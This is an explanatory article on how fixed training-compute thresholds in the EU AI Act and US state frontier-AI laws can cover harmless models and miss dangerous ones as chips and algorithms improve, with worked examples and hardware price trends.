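# Fixed training-compute thresholds: how one line can catch too many AI models and miss dangerous ones

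## What is a compute threshold, and what do today's laws use it for?

A compute threshold is a legal rule that applies to AI models whose training took more than a set amount of arithmetic. The developer estimates how many operations it takes to train a model, and if the total exceeds the figure in the law, the developer takes on extra duties. The European Union (EU) sets its main threshold at 10^25 operations. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that set theirs ten times higher, at 10^26.

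Legislators want compute thresholds to pick out a small group of very capable general models, because a model that can write software or explain chemistry might also help someone mount a cyberattack or make a weapon. They use the number of training operations as a proxy for that danger. But the thresholds stay fixed as the technology changes. Chips get cheaper, so more developers can afford a training run above the threshold. Training methods also improve, so a model can reach a given ability with fewer operations and may stay below the threshold.

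### How to count the operations

The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that computers use for fractions. Chip makers quote speed in a similar-looking unit, operations per second, and people often confuse the two. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) illustrates the difference with an Nvidia A100 chip, which has a speed of 312 trillion operations per second and performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations if it runs for a week. It would take some 53,000 such chips to reach 10^25 operations in a week. The laws count total operations, so a small cluster that runs for a year and a large one that runs for a month can reach the same total.

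Nobody tallies the operations one by one. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) describe two shortcuts, and the first works from the design of the model. A language model consists of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and it reads text in tokens, pieces that are on average a little shorter than a word. In a dense model every parameter takes part in processing every token. Each token then costs about six operations per parameter: two to make a prediction, and four to work out how the parameters should change. Hence:

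training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Take an invented model with 100 billion parameters and 17 trillion tokens of training text:

6 × (1.0 × 10^11) × (1.7 × 10^13) ≈ 1.02 × 10^25 FLOP

That is just over the European line. The other shortcut multiplies the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that peak they achieved. Suppose the same developer ran 8,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 30 days at half their peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second each. The result is 1.03 × 10^25 operations, close to the first estimate.

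The amount of training data affects compute as much as model size does, so a small model can use more compute than a larger one. In the European Commission's guidelines, a sample model with 600 million parameters trained on 36 trillion tokens used 1.3 × 10^23 operations, while one with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens used 7.5 × 10^22.

When a model is near the threshold, the training a developer has to count can determine whether it crosses. If the invented model had seen 16 trillion tokens, its main training run would come to 9.6 × 10^24, which is below the threshold. But developers continue training a model after that first run (pre-training), by fine-tuning it on selected examples or by using reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. Heim and Koessler wanted the law to count only pre-training. They argued that the research linking compute to performance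 is based on pre-training, and that fine-tuning usually added only about 1%, or 14% in the largest case they knew of apart from a small robotics model. Adding 1% would leave the invented model below the threshold, but adding 14% would put it over, at 1.09 × 10^25. Those percentages date from 2024 and are a poor guide to models in training now.

By contrast, all the laws discussed here count the later stages too. The Commission's general rule is to include all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. If a developer generates 100 private training samples and keeps the best ten, it must count the compute used to generate all 100. It may leave out safety tests, failed experiments, and the compute that trained a "parent" model in distillation, a method in which a smaller model learns from the outputs of a larger one. A distilled model can therefore have abilities that its own compute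 count does not reflect.

The European Commission accepts an estimate of training compute that is, in the developer's best judgement, accurate to within 30%. A reported 9.0 × 10^24 could therefore really be 1.17 × 10^25. Heim and Koessler did not think the exact method was critical, because the compute used in large training runs was growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, 30% is a little over two months' growth. Their reasoning is fair for the largest developers, whose models exceed the threshold by a wide margin, but less so for a firm whose model is very close to it.

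### Why lawmakers settled on training compute

Regulators use training compute largely because developers can estimate it before a model exists, and regulators want to hear about powerful models before their release. Large training runs take months of planning, and developers have to reserve the chips in advance, so they can know roughly how much compute they will use. The Commission therefore expects them to make their estimate before pre-training starts. Direct tests of what a model can do come later, and nobody knows how many people will use it until it is released.

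Training compute is also convenient because it combines the size of the model and the amount of data in a single number, where a rule might otherwise need a limit for each. Heim and Koessler point out that outsiders can check it to some extent, because a company that rents out chips knows how many it supplied and for how long without seeing the customer's code.

Compute thresholds would be of little use if compute were unrelated to capability. Scaling laws describe how the two are connected. As training compute rises, a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts data, falls along a fairly regular curve. Lower loss tends to go with greater ability, and greater ability can bring greater risk. Each of these links is weaker than the one before. Heim and Koessler, who favour compute thresholds, call compute "a crude proxy for model capabilities and an even cruder proxy for risks", and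 want it used only as a first filter to select models for closer examination. The Commission also describes compute in its guidelines as an imperfect proxy, but the most suitable one at present.

### The lines on the books in December 2026

The 10^26 figure comes from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. The order required companies to notify the federal government of any planned or ongoing training run above that size. They also had to report how they protected the model's weights (its trained parameters) and share the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the state laws use the same number.

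The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, once its training compute exceeds 10^25. A model with such capabilities counts as posing systemic risk. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2026) amended the Act in July 2026 but left this threshold unchanged. The European Commission's *Article 51* page, which reproduces the Act as of 27 July and marks the Omnibus changes, shows no changes to the article and still lists 10^25. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April, in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold and that it had not committed to doing so.

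Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties by evaluating models, restricting their access to the market and fining developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Developers of models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*.

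The European Commission uses a lower figure, 10^23 operations, to help decide whether a model is general-purpose. The figure appears in its guidelines, which do not bind developers or courts, and not in the Act. A model meets the indicator if its training compute exceeds 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. The Commission treats this as a rule of thumb. For example, a model that can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose even if its training used 10^24 operations. A model below 10^23 still counts if it can do a wide range of tasks.

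Three US states have enacted laws on frontier models, the most capable in existence, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The first, California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), has applied since 1 January 2026. It defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who trains, or starts to train, a general model with more than 10^26 operations. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, also had revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the statute, and National Law Review's July summary, *California’s SB 53* (2026), gives the same two figures.

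New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally used a somewhat different test, covering models that exceeded 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in compute (MultiState, *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*). An amendment that the governor signed on 27 March 2026 changed the definition to match California's. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Wiley, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). Illinois's law takes effect the same day, but its framework and audit duties do not start until 2028 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). In December 2026, only the European and Californian thresholds have legal effect.

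The table's entries for New York and Illinois follow the text of New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

| Line | Status, December 2026 | What crossing it triggers | Revenue floor | Can the developer rebut? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, 10^25: systemic risk | In force | Notice to the Commission within two weeks; model evaluations; risk assessment and mitigation; incident reports; cybersecurity | None | Yes, chiefly by showing that the model falls short of the most advanced ones |
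| EU, 10^23: general-purpose indicator | In use as non-binding guidance | Technical documentation; information for firms that build on the model; copyright policy; summary of training content | None | Yes, by showing that the model can do only a narrow set of tasks |
| California, 10^26 | In force | All: transparency report at release; incident reports within 15 days. Large developers: public safety framework; summaries of risk assessments | $500 million, for the heavier duties | No |
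| New York, 10^26 | From 1 January 2027 | As in California, but incident reports within 72 hours; large developers also file a disclosure statement | $500 million, for the heavier duties | No |
| Illinois, 10^26 | From 1 January 2027 | As in New York, plus a yearly outside audit of large developers; framework and audit from 2028 | $500 million, for the heavier duties | No |

The state laws count both integer and floating-point operations, while the AI Act mentions only floating-point operations. The difference matters little in practice as long as most training uses floating-point arithmetic.

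Rebutting the European presumption is harder than it may appear from the table. The developer bears the burden of proof and can submit benchmark results, or forecasts of them if training is not finished. The European Commission's guidelines require arguments that "manifestly" call the presumption into question. A developer cannot rebut the presumption by citing its safety measures, because the Commission considers that a model with safeguards still poses the underlying risk. The developer's duties also continue while the Commission decides. However, the Commission compares the model with the most advanced models at the time of the notification, so a model only slightly above 10^25 should presumably become easier to exempt as the most advanced models improve.

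The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25 if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above that line. The state laws have no counterpart to either power. Their 10^26 threshold is fixed, and the one adjustment they make, a revenue floor, depends on the size of the company. A firm with a very capable model and modest revenue has to publish a transparency report and report incidents, but it need not publish a safety framework. In New York and Illinois, the civil penalty clauses name only large frontier developers, so there is little to enforce even those lighter duties against a smaller firm.

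### Two ways for a line to go wrong

A threshold is over-inclusive if it covers models or developers that do not pose the risk the rule aims at, and under-inclusive if it leaves out models that do. What the risk is depends on the law. The three states define a catastrophic risk as one of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must play a specified part in it, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. The EU's notion of systemic risk is broader and takes in serious harm to public health, safety or fundamental rights. With "dangerous" as shorthand for whichever risk the law has in view, there are four possibilities:

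| | Dangerous | Not dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| **Above the line** | Covered, as intended | Covered without need: the line is over-inclusive |
| **Below the line** | Missed: the line is under-inclusive | Left alone, as intended |

California's legislators considered both the risk of regulating too many models and the risk of missing dangerous ones. In the findings at the start of SB 53, they state the aim of "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". They also acknowledge that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and that the state may then need another law.

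Lawmakers can raise a compute threshold that only covers too many models, or lower one that only misses dangerous models, but neither change fixes a threshold that does both. Suppose the threshold is 10^25 operations. One developer used 3 × 10^25 operations on an outdated method and got a mediocre chatbot. Another used 8 × 10^24 on a much better method, and its model can guide a novice through making a pathogen. The law covers only the chatbot. Exempting it would mean raising the threshold to 3 × 10^25 or more, which would leave the dangerous model even further below the line. Lowering the threshold below 8 × 10^24 would cover the dangerous model, but also the chatbot and any harmless model in between. No single threshold can cover the dangerous model and exempt the chatbot, because the dangerous model used less compute.

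Heim and Koessler wrote in 2024 that it "is not obvious" which way a threshold should move. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it, since capable models then need less compute. But better algorithms and cheaper chips also bring less wealthy developers within the threshold's scope, which is a reason to raise it.

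## How can the same line be too wide and too narrow at once?

Cheaper chips and better algorithms both make AI models cheaper to build, but they have different effects under a law that counts operations. Cheaper chips let more developers afford to cross a threshold, though a run of 10^26 operations still produces the same model as before. Better algorithms make models on both sides of the threshold more capable for the same number of operations.

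### From money to operations to ability

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe training as a pair of conversions. The developer spends a sum of money, i, and hardware converts it into a number of operations, b. Algorithms then convert the operations into performance, q:

b = f_h(i)

q = f_a(b) = f_a(f_h(i))

The function f_h stands for hardware price-performance and f_a for algorithmic efficiency. Both improve over time, and together they can make training much cheaper. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021.

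Pilz and his co-authors split the consequences into an access effect and a performance effect. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less, so more developers can reach it. The performance effect is that a given sum buys more performance, so the biggest spenders can do things nobody could do before. *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe, 2020) had already described the same two effects for methods that need less training data.

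To show how the effects combine, Pilz and colleagues imagine a large company, a mid-sized firm and an individual, each with a fixed budget. As efficiency improves, the large company is the first to train a model with a new ability, "Capability X". The mid-sized firm can do so later, and the individual eventually. By then the large company's models have abilities that the others cannot reach. If Capability X is dangerous, the risk spreads in the same order. They conclude that overseeing the biggest spenders helps with the most severe risks, "at least for a time".

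Their model doesn't include a legal threshold, but one is easy to add. Suppose the large company's first model with Capability X took just over 10^26 operations, and the law's threshold is 10^26. The mid-sized firm later builds a model with the same dangerous ability. If it caught up only because chips got cheaper, its model also took more than 10^26 operations, and the law covers it. If it caught up because algorithms got better, its model took fewer operations than the large company's, and the law may not cover it.

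### What the two trends do to a fixed line

Let T be the threshold in operations, and p(t) the price of one operation in year t. Let D0 be the number of operations that a particular dangerous ability required in year 0, and A(t) the factor by which algorithms have improved since then. It follows that:

cost of crossing the line = T × p(t)

operations the danger needs = D0 / A(t)

cost of producing the danger = p(t) × D0 / A(t)

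In this illustrative example, the line and the compute needed to train a dangerous model both start at 10^26 operations, and a training run of that size costs $100 million. Each year, a dollar buys 1.3 times as many operations as the year before, and algorithmic efficiency triples.

| Year | Cost of crossing the line | Operations the danger needs | Cost of producing the danger |
|---|---|---|---|
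| 0 | $100 million | 1.0 × 10^26 | $100 million |
| 1 | $77 million | 3.3 × 10^25 | $26 million |
| 2 | $59 million | 1.1 × 10^25 | $6.6 million |
| 3 | $45.5 million | 3.7 × 10^24 | $1.7 million |

After three years, crossing the line costs a bit less than half of what it did, and training a dangerous model costs about a sixtieth. Cheaper hardware lowers both costs, while better algorithms lower only the cost of training a dangerous model. If algorithms had not improved, both costs would be $45.5 million, and anyone who trained a dangerous model would still reach the line. If chip prices had not fallen, crossing the line would cost $100 million and training a dangerous model $3.7 million.

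A developer with a fixed budget of $10 million could buy 10^25 operations in year 0, a tenth of what a dangerous model would then require. After about 1.7 years, it could train a dangerous model with about 1.6 × 10^25 operations, but it could not afford to cross the line until almost year nine. For the seven years in between, it could build a dangerous model without coming under the law, and would not have to hide anything or split up its training run.

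*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes better hardware and better algorithms as both eroding controls on computing over time, because both lower the hardware cost of a given ability. A policy that tries to keep chips from certain buyers can treat the two together, since hardware cost is the right measure for it. A threshold in operations is different, because only better algorithms reduce the number of operations needed to train a dangerous model. *The Closing Window* (2026) separates the problems in a similar way. Better algorithms can bring a dangerous model below the threshold even on a cluster that the authorities monitor, and they can also make it possible to train one on a cluster too small for anyone to monitor.

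The distinction also affects how a regulator should respond. By the third year in this example, it would have to lower the line to 3.7 × 10^24 to keep it at the dangerous ability, or raise it to 2.2 × 10^26 to keep it at a cost of $100 million. Article 51 of the AI Act, in the European Commission's consolidated text, lists both "algorithmic improvements" and "increased hardware efficiency" as reasons to amend the thresholds. Heim and Koessler suspect that the mention of hardware is a misunderstanding, because cheaper operations don't change the risk from a model of a given size. They add that raising the line only to spare small developers means accepting more risk.

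The real numbers are much less certain than those in the table. Estimates of algorithmic progress run from threefold to sixtyfold a year, according to *The Closing Window*. At sixtyfold, the compute needed for the dangerous ability in the example would fall below even the European line of 10^25 in about seven months, compared with just over two years at threefold. Progress also varies with the task. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, estimate that methods shared across the industry cut the compute needed for a given score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, by a factor of 7.5 between early 2023 and late 2024. The factor was 11 for a set of difficult mathematics problems. Neither test measures a dangerous ability, so A(t) for hacking or biology could be quite different.

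D0, the number of operations it takes to train a dangerous model, is even harder to estimate. Pilz and his co-authors point out that a model's predictions improve continuously with compute, but a capability such as solving programming problems can appear abruptly. Lawmakers who set a threshold before anyone has built a dangerous model therefore have to guess D0.

### Absolute and relative standards of danger

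The worked example uses an absolute standard of danger, by which a model is dangerous if it has a particular ability, whatever other models can do. By a relative standard, a model is dangerous only if it adds risk beyond what existing models and defences allow for. Suppose a new model can guide a novice through making a pathogen, but anyone can already download five others that do it equally well. The new model is dangerous by the absolute standard but may not be by the relative one.

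AI risk researchers make a similar distinction between absolute and marginal risk. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) defines marginal risk as the difference in risk from some baseline, such as what a human can do, the state of the world in an earlier year, the company's previous model or a competitor's model.

Whether a model counts as dangerous depends partly on the baseline it is compared with. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* contrasts a "pre-AI" baseline, such as the technology of 2023, with a "post-AI" baseline that includes the riskiest models already available. Because a pre-AI baseline is fixed, a model that adds a serious risk to the technology of 2023 will still do so in 2030. A standard with this baseline therefore works much like an absolute one. With a post-AI baseline, a model that counted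 as dangerous when it was new can stop counting as dangerous once other models have caught up.

California's SB 53 has something close to a pre-AI baseline. In the text that AGORA reproduces, the definition of catastrophic risk excludes information only if the public can already get it in a substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model, the statute's term for a broad, general AI model. A developer can therefore cite a textbook, but not a rival's chatbot, to show that the information was already available.

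There is a good case for a relative standard in some areas. If a search engine already returns the same instructions, a model that repeats them adds little risk. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues proposed judging models with publicly available weights by their marginal risk, meaning the risk they add to existing technology, but found too little research to say how much they add. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) considers marginal risk usually the better measure when AI worsens an existing problem, such as cyberattacks, rather than creates a new one, such as an AI that escapes human control.

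However, a relative standard with a moving baseline can hide a growing danger. If each model is only slightly riskier than the last, none looks dangerous, but the risk keeps rising. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) and Williams and colleagues both compare this to boiling a frog. A model that merely matches its competitors can also add risk, because accidents such as harmful health advice become more common as more people use such models. Williams and colleagues remark that an aviation company could hardly persuade a regulator to let it relax its safety measures by pointing out that a competitor had caused more deaths. So the models a threshold covers may still be harmful even if they are "behind the frontier."

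### Why equally efficient developers produce only one error

Under an absolute standard, if all developers are equally efficient, a single number, D0 / A(t), separates the dangerous models from the harmless ones among those trained at the same time. A line below that number covers some harmless models, and a line above it misses some dangerous ones, but no line can do both.

The compute needed to train a dangerous model, D0 / A(t), falls as algorithms improve, so a fixed line can go from too wide to too narrow, but not back. If that amount had started at 10^27 operations, a line at 10^26 would have been too wide for about two years and too narrow after that.

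In the worked example, the line is in the right place in year 0 and afterwards is too narrow but never too wide. By the third year, a model just above the line has the ability that would have taken 2.7 × 10^27 operations at the start. Every model above the line is dangerous, and so is every model from 3.7 × 10^24 operations up to the line. Cheaper chips may by then have brought a start-up or a university over the line. The law burdens them, and they may have little money to comply, but it is not over-inclusive by the absolute standard, because their models can do the dangerous thing too.

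Under a relative standard, a fixed line becomes too wide instead. Suppose a model counts as dangerous only if its training compute is within a factor of ten of the largest run so far. If the largest run is 10^27 operations in year 0, a line at 10^26 is exactly right. Now let the largest run grow fourfold a year, the historical rate that Heim and Koessler used. After three years it is 6.4 × 10^28, and only models above 6.4 × 10^27 count as dangerous. The law still covers everything above 10^26, including models with less than a six-hundredth of the compute of the largest one. Algorithmic progress doesn't change this result if it helps everyone equally, because the model with more compute is still the better one.

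The largest training runs have grown faster than falling chip prices alone would allow, because the leading companies have also spent more. Training GPT-3 cost OpenAI about $4.6 million in 2020, according to figures that Pilz and his co-authors collected, while GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million in 2023.

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, estimated how this growth would change the number of models above a fixed line. They projected the world's total AI compute, growing about fourfold a year, and divided the part used for training among large and small runs in the proportions they found for 2017 to 2023. Their median forecast was 81 released models above 10^26 by the end of 2028, up from about two in April 2025, with more added each year than the year before. If the line stayed at a tenth of the largest run to date, it would catch a median of 14 to 16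 new models a year from 2025 to 2028. The figures are uncertain (the 90% interval for the 81 models is 45 to 148), but the contrast between the two lines follows from the growth of the largest runs and does not depend on the details.

The forecast estimates how many models will be well behind the largest in compute, but a relative standard also requires them to be well behind in ability, which the forecast does not show. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) describes AI development with diminishing returns to compute, so that the leaders' advantage shrinks and developers with modest resources end up with models that are nearly as capable. In that case, a model trained with far less compute than the largest could still be close to the frontier in ability, and the relative standard would no longer justify raising the line so much. Pilz and his co-authors also allow for this. They expect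 leaders to keep their advantage only if better performance continues to make a model more useful, and they cite recognising handwritten digits as a task where it stopped doing so long ago.

### An efficient leader below the line and a laggard above it

Real developers differ in efficiency. The largest companies can attract the best researchers, and they increasingly keep their methods secret. OpenAI published details of the architecture, data and algorithms behind GPT-2 in 2019, but almost none for GPT-4 in 2023. As Pilz and his co-authors point out, some companies also design their own chips and probably pay less for computing than outsiders do. Both p(t) and A(t) can therefore differ between companies.

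Suppose one developer, the leader, gets ten times as much out of each operation as another, the laggard. The leader trains a model with 5 × 10^25 operations and the laggard trains one with 2 × 10^26. The laggard would need 5 × 10^26 operations, two and a half times what it used, to match the leader's model. But a law with a line at 10^26 covers the laggard's model and not the leader's.

Now suppose a dangerous ability takes 3 × 10^26 operations with the laggard's methods, and so 3 × 10^25 with the leader's. The leader's model has the ability and the laggard's does not, so the law is wrong about both by the absolute standard. It is also wrong by a relative standard if the leader's model is the most capable one available, because the laggard's model would then add little to what people can already do.

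More generally, if reaching the dangerous capability takes D operations with the laggard's methods and the leader is E times as efficient, both errors are possible whenever the line is between D / E and D, which in this example is 3 × 10^25 to 3 × 10^26. Outside that range only one error is possible: a lower line can be too wide, and a higher one too narrow.

By the absolute standard, this double error is temporary. If everyone's algorithms improve threefold a year, the range drops to between 10^25 and 10^26 after one year. From then on, even the laggard's models are dangerous if they cross the line, so the law's only remaining error is missing dangerous models below it. When two developers differ tenfold in efficiency, the whole range takes about two years to fall past a fixed line. By a relative standard, the double error can continue for as long as the laggard stays behind the leader.

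The same thing can happen with an old model and a new one. Suppose a company trained a model in year 0 with 2 × 10^26 operations, when the dangerous ability took 3 × 10^26. Three years later, with algorithms 27 times more efficient, the ability takes 1.1 × 10^25. The law still covers the old model, which never had the ability, but misses a new model, from any company, that has the ability and was trained with 5 × 10^25 operations.

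There is some evidence that efficiency varies enough for this to matter. Mertens and colleagues compared 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They related each model's MMLU-Pro score to its training compute, release period and developer, then calculated how much extra compute would have had the same effect as a change of developer. By their estimate, Microsoft used compute about 60 times as efficiently as a group of small developers did, and DeepSeek 2.3 times as efficiently. Among models from a single company, after allowing for release period, those at the 90th percentile used compute 41 times as efficiently as those at the 10th, a much larger gap than the tenfold one in the example.

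I would not read too much into the largest of these numbers, however.

The estimates for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have standard errors almost as large as the estimates, and the compute figures for the large proprietary models are themselves estimates from a single outside source. Part of a developer's measured advantage may also come from using a larger "teacher" model, whose compute the European guidelines don't count. At the frontier, the study attributes 80–90% of performance to compute, so a leader with a quarter of its rival's compute would have been unusual there. Large gaps were more typical of smaller models.

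The data end in March 2025, though, and leave out reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Anthropic may since have become a real example of an efficient leader. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家, its co-founder Sam McCandlish said in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. He also said the company believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors (*Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026).

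### Uneven defences

Both errors can also occur when society learns to defend against some dangers faster than others. Pilz and his co-authors expect that in cybersecurity, companies with the most advanced models could find and fix weaknesses before attackers with less advanced models exploit them. They are less hopeful about biology, where even a very capable model may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent that someone designed with a weaker model.

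The earlier formula can also account for defences. If they multiply the compute that an attacker's model needs by R(t), training a dangerous model takes D0 × R(t) / A(t) operations. Suppose that in year 0 it took 10^26 operations to train a model that was dangerous for hacking or for making a pathogen, and that algorithms are 27 times more efficient after three years. If defenders have fixed enough software to raise R(t) for hacking to 100, a dangerous hacking model now takes 3.7 × 10^26 operations. A model that can help make a pathogen takes only 3.7 × 10^24 if biological defences have not improved.

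A line at 10^26 operations is now too low for hacking and too high for pathogens. A general model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations could still help with a pathogen, so the law is right to cover it, even if its developer has to spend time on a hacking risk that is now small. The law covers a model needlessly only if the model also lacks the biological ability, perhaps because its developer built it mainly for programming and kept biology out of the training data.

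Heim and Koessler regard the rate of algorithmic progress as the fastest a threshold might need to fall, because better defences could slow the fall or even reverse it. That limit holds only if defences keep up with attackers. If attackers become more numerous or more skilled, R(t) could drop below one, and the threshold would have to fall faster than algorithms improve.

### Laws that serve both standards

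A law with both an absolute and a relative aim can seem too wide and too narrow at once, even if developers are equally efficient and defences do not change. The table uses the third year of the earlier examples, when training a model that poses the absolute danger takes 3.7 × 10^24 operations and only models above 6.4 × 10^27 count under the relative standard.

| Training compute | Does a 10^26 line cover it? | Dangerous by the absolute standard? | Dangerous by the relative standard? |
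|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | No | Yes | No |
| 2 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 10^28 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Someone who cares about absolute danger will object that the law misses the smallest model and want a lower line, while someone who cares about the frontier will object that it covers the middle model and want a higher one. Both are right by their own standard.

The AI Act has this problem to some extent. It treats serious harm as an absolute standard, but it measures capabilities against the most advanced models and requires the Commission to amend the thresholds so that they "reflect the state of the art". Heim and Koessler interpret the definition as covering whichever models are at or above the frontier at any given time, and infer that the threshold should move as the frontier does.

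The two aims are further apart in California. SB 53 sets an absolute standard, with fixed figures for deaths and damage. But its findings call for legislation "to track the frontier", and by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definition of a frontier model so that it applies to models at the frontier. The department does not have to find the smallest training run that could lead to a catastrophe. If the frontier means the largest training runs, tracking it would mean raising the line as those runs grow. If it means the most capable models, tracking it might mean lowering the line, since some of Anthropic's have used less than 10^26 operations.

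## How fast is cheaper compute lowering the price of crossing the line?

Between 2023 and 2025, a dollar spent on new AI chips bought about 50% more computing power each year. For developers who own their chips, that steadily lowers the price of crossing a fixed threshold. Smaller developers usually rent, however, and crossing it became more expensive for them in 2026 because rental prices rose. An hour on an Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022, cost a third more in October 2026 than a year before, or perhaps 60% more, depending on the measure.

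### What a dollar of chips buys

Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI hardware, divided the total computing power of the AI chips sold in each quarter from early 2023 to the end of 2025 by what buyers spent on them. The sample covers 24 chips, weighted by spending. After inflation, performance per dollar grew by 49% a year, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. At that rate, the price of a computing operation falls by about a third every year and halves every 1.7 years.

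At Epoch AI's rate, the cost of crossing the line in the previous section's worked example would fall to 30% of its starting level after three years, instead of 45.5%. At the same rate, a budget that reaches the European threshold of 10^25 operations today would reach the American threshold of 10^26 in just under six years, or in four and a half to seven and a half years across the interval.

The improvement was uneven. Performance per dollar rose by only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers switched to Blackwell, Nvidia's newer generation of chips. Twelve quarters with a single change of generation are limited data for fitting a trend, but a longer comparison gives a similar rate. Nvidia's GB300, which went on sale in 2025, gives about 37 times as much performance per dollar as its P100 of 2016, which is also about 49% a year. An older Epoch AI analysis found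 slower growth, at 33% a year for graphics processors (GPUs) in general (doubling every 2.46 years) and 40% a year for those used in machine learning (doubling every 2.07 years).

Some companies pay much less for compute than others. In Epoch AI's figures, Google's TPU v6e chip gives almost six times as much performance per dollar as an H100. The comparison favors Google because it uses what Google pays its manufacturing partners, while the H100's price includes Nvidia's large profit margin. An outside developer could not have bought at Google's price. But a developer that bought Nvidia's best chip at the start of the period and again at the end would still have seen performance per dollar grow by about 48% a year, so in-house chips don't explain the trend.

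### Better chips, shorter numbers and busier clusters

Nearly all of the gain in compute per dollar comes from new chips rather than from old ones getting cheaper. Epoch AI puts the price of an H100 at $30,000 in 2023 and $26,000 in 2025. After inflation, a dollar spent on H100s bought 25% more compute at the end of 2025 than at the start of 2023, or about 8% more a year. In *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, Rahman measured much faster growth in chip performance, with the number of 16-bit operations a chip performs per second rising 36% a year. Rahman attributes this to better manufacturing, which fits more transistors on each chip, and to designs specialised for AI.

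Lower-precision arithmetic is a separate source of cheaper compute. A computer can store a number in 32, 16, 8 or even 4 bits. Using fewer bits makes each number less precise but lets the chip process more numbers per second. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) measures speed with 32-bit numbers, which are precise to about seven decimal places, so that readers can compare old chips with new ones. Epoch AI multiplies each chip's speed by the number of bits, so a chip that performs twice as many 8-bit operations as 16-bit ones gets the same score in either format.

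The AI Act and the state laws make no such adjustment. They don't specify how precise an operation has to be, so an 8-bit operation counts as much as a 16-bit one. A developer who switches from 16 bits to 8 on such a chip can perform up to twice as many countable operations for the same money. A full doubling equals 21 months of ordinary hardware progress, on top of Epoch AI's trend. Developers can repeat this gain only a few times, because few bits are left to remove.

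Developers can also lower the price by raising utilisation, the share of a chip's peak speed that a training run achieves. Chips in a large cluster spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another. Epoch AI's trend is based on the peak speeds in manufacturers' specification sheets, so it leaves out gains in utilisation. Going from 40% to 50% of peak would give a developer 25% more operations per dollar, as much as about seven months of hardware improvement. These gains will run out too, because utilisation can't exceed 100%.

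### Why rents can rise while chips improve

The price of renting a GPU can change while the price of buying one stays the same, because rent covers more than the card and depends on how many other renters want the same hours. If an H100 bought for $26,000 runs without a break for five years, the card alone costs its owner 59 cents an hour. Even at their low point in October 2025, H100s on one-year contracts rented for $1.70 an hour, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), a market report by a research firm that also helps AI companies find chips to rent. The difference has to cover the rest of the server, the building, the network, electricity, interest, idle hours and profit.

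Memory is the clearest case. In the first quarter of 2026, SemiAnalysis found that contract prices for two common types of memory had risen from a year earlier, to about four times as much for LPDDR5 and five times for DDR5. Server makers raised their prices by more than the memory had cost them. At those prices, some operators no longer expected a good return, so they delayed or cancelled new clusters, and the chips meant for those clusters never reached the rental market. Epoch AI's trend doesn't directly reflect any of this, since it ends in 2025 and uses the price of the card or module rather than the full server.

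Epoch AI also counts chips when they are sold, even if they aren't yet in use. Unused chips are included in the purchase statistics but don't help anyone renting compute. Data centres may not have room for all the chips sold. The advisory firm 451 Research estimates that running the GPU servers due to ship by the end of 2030 will take more than 60 gigawatts of additional data-centre capacity, as reported by 吳 (2026) in *標普全球推出首批 GPU 算力價格指標 將 AI 算力變大宗商品*.

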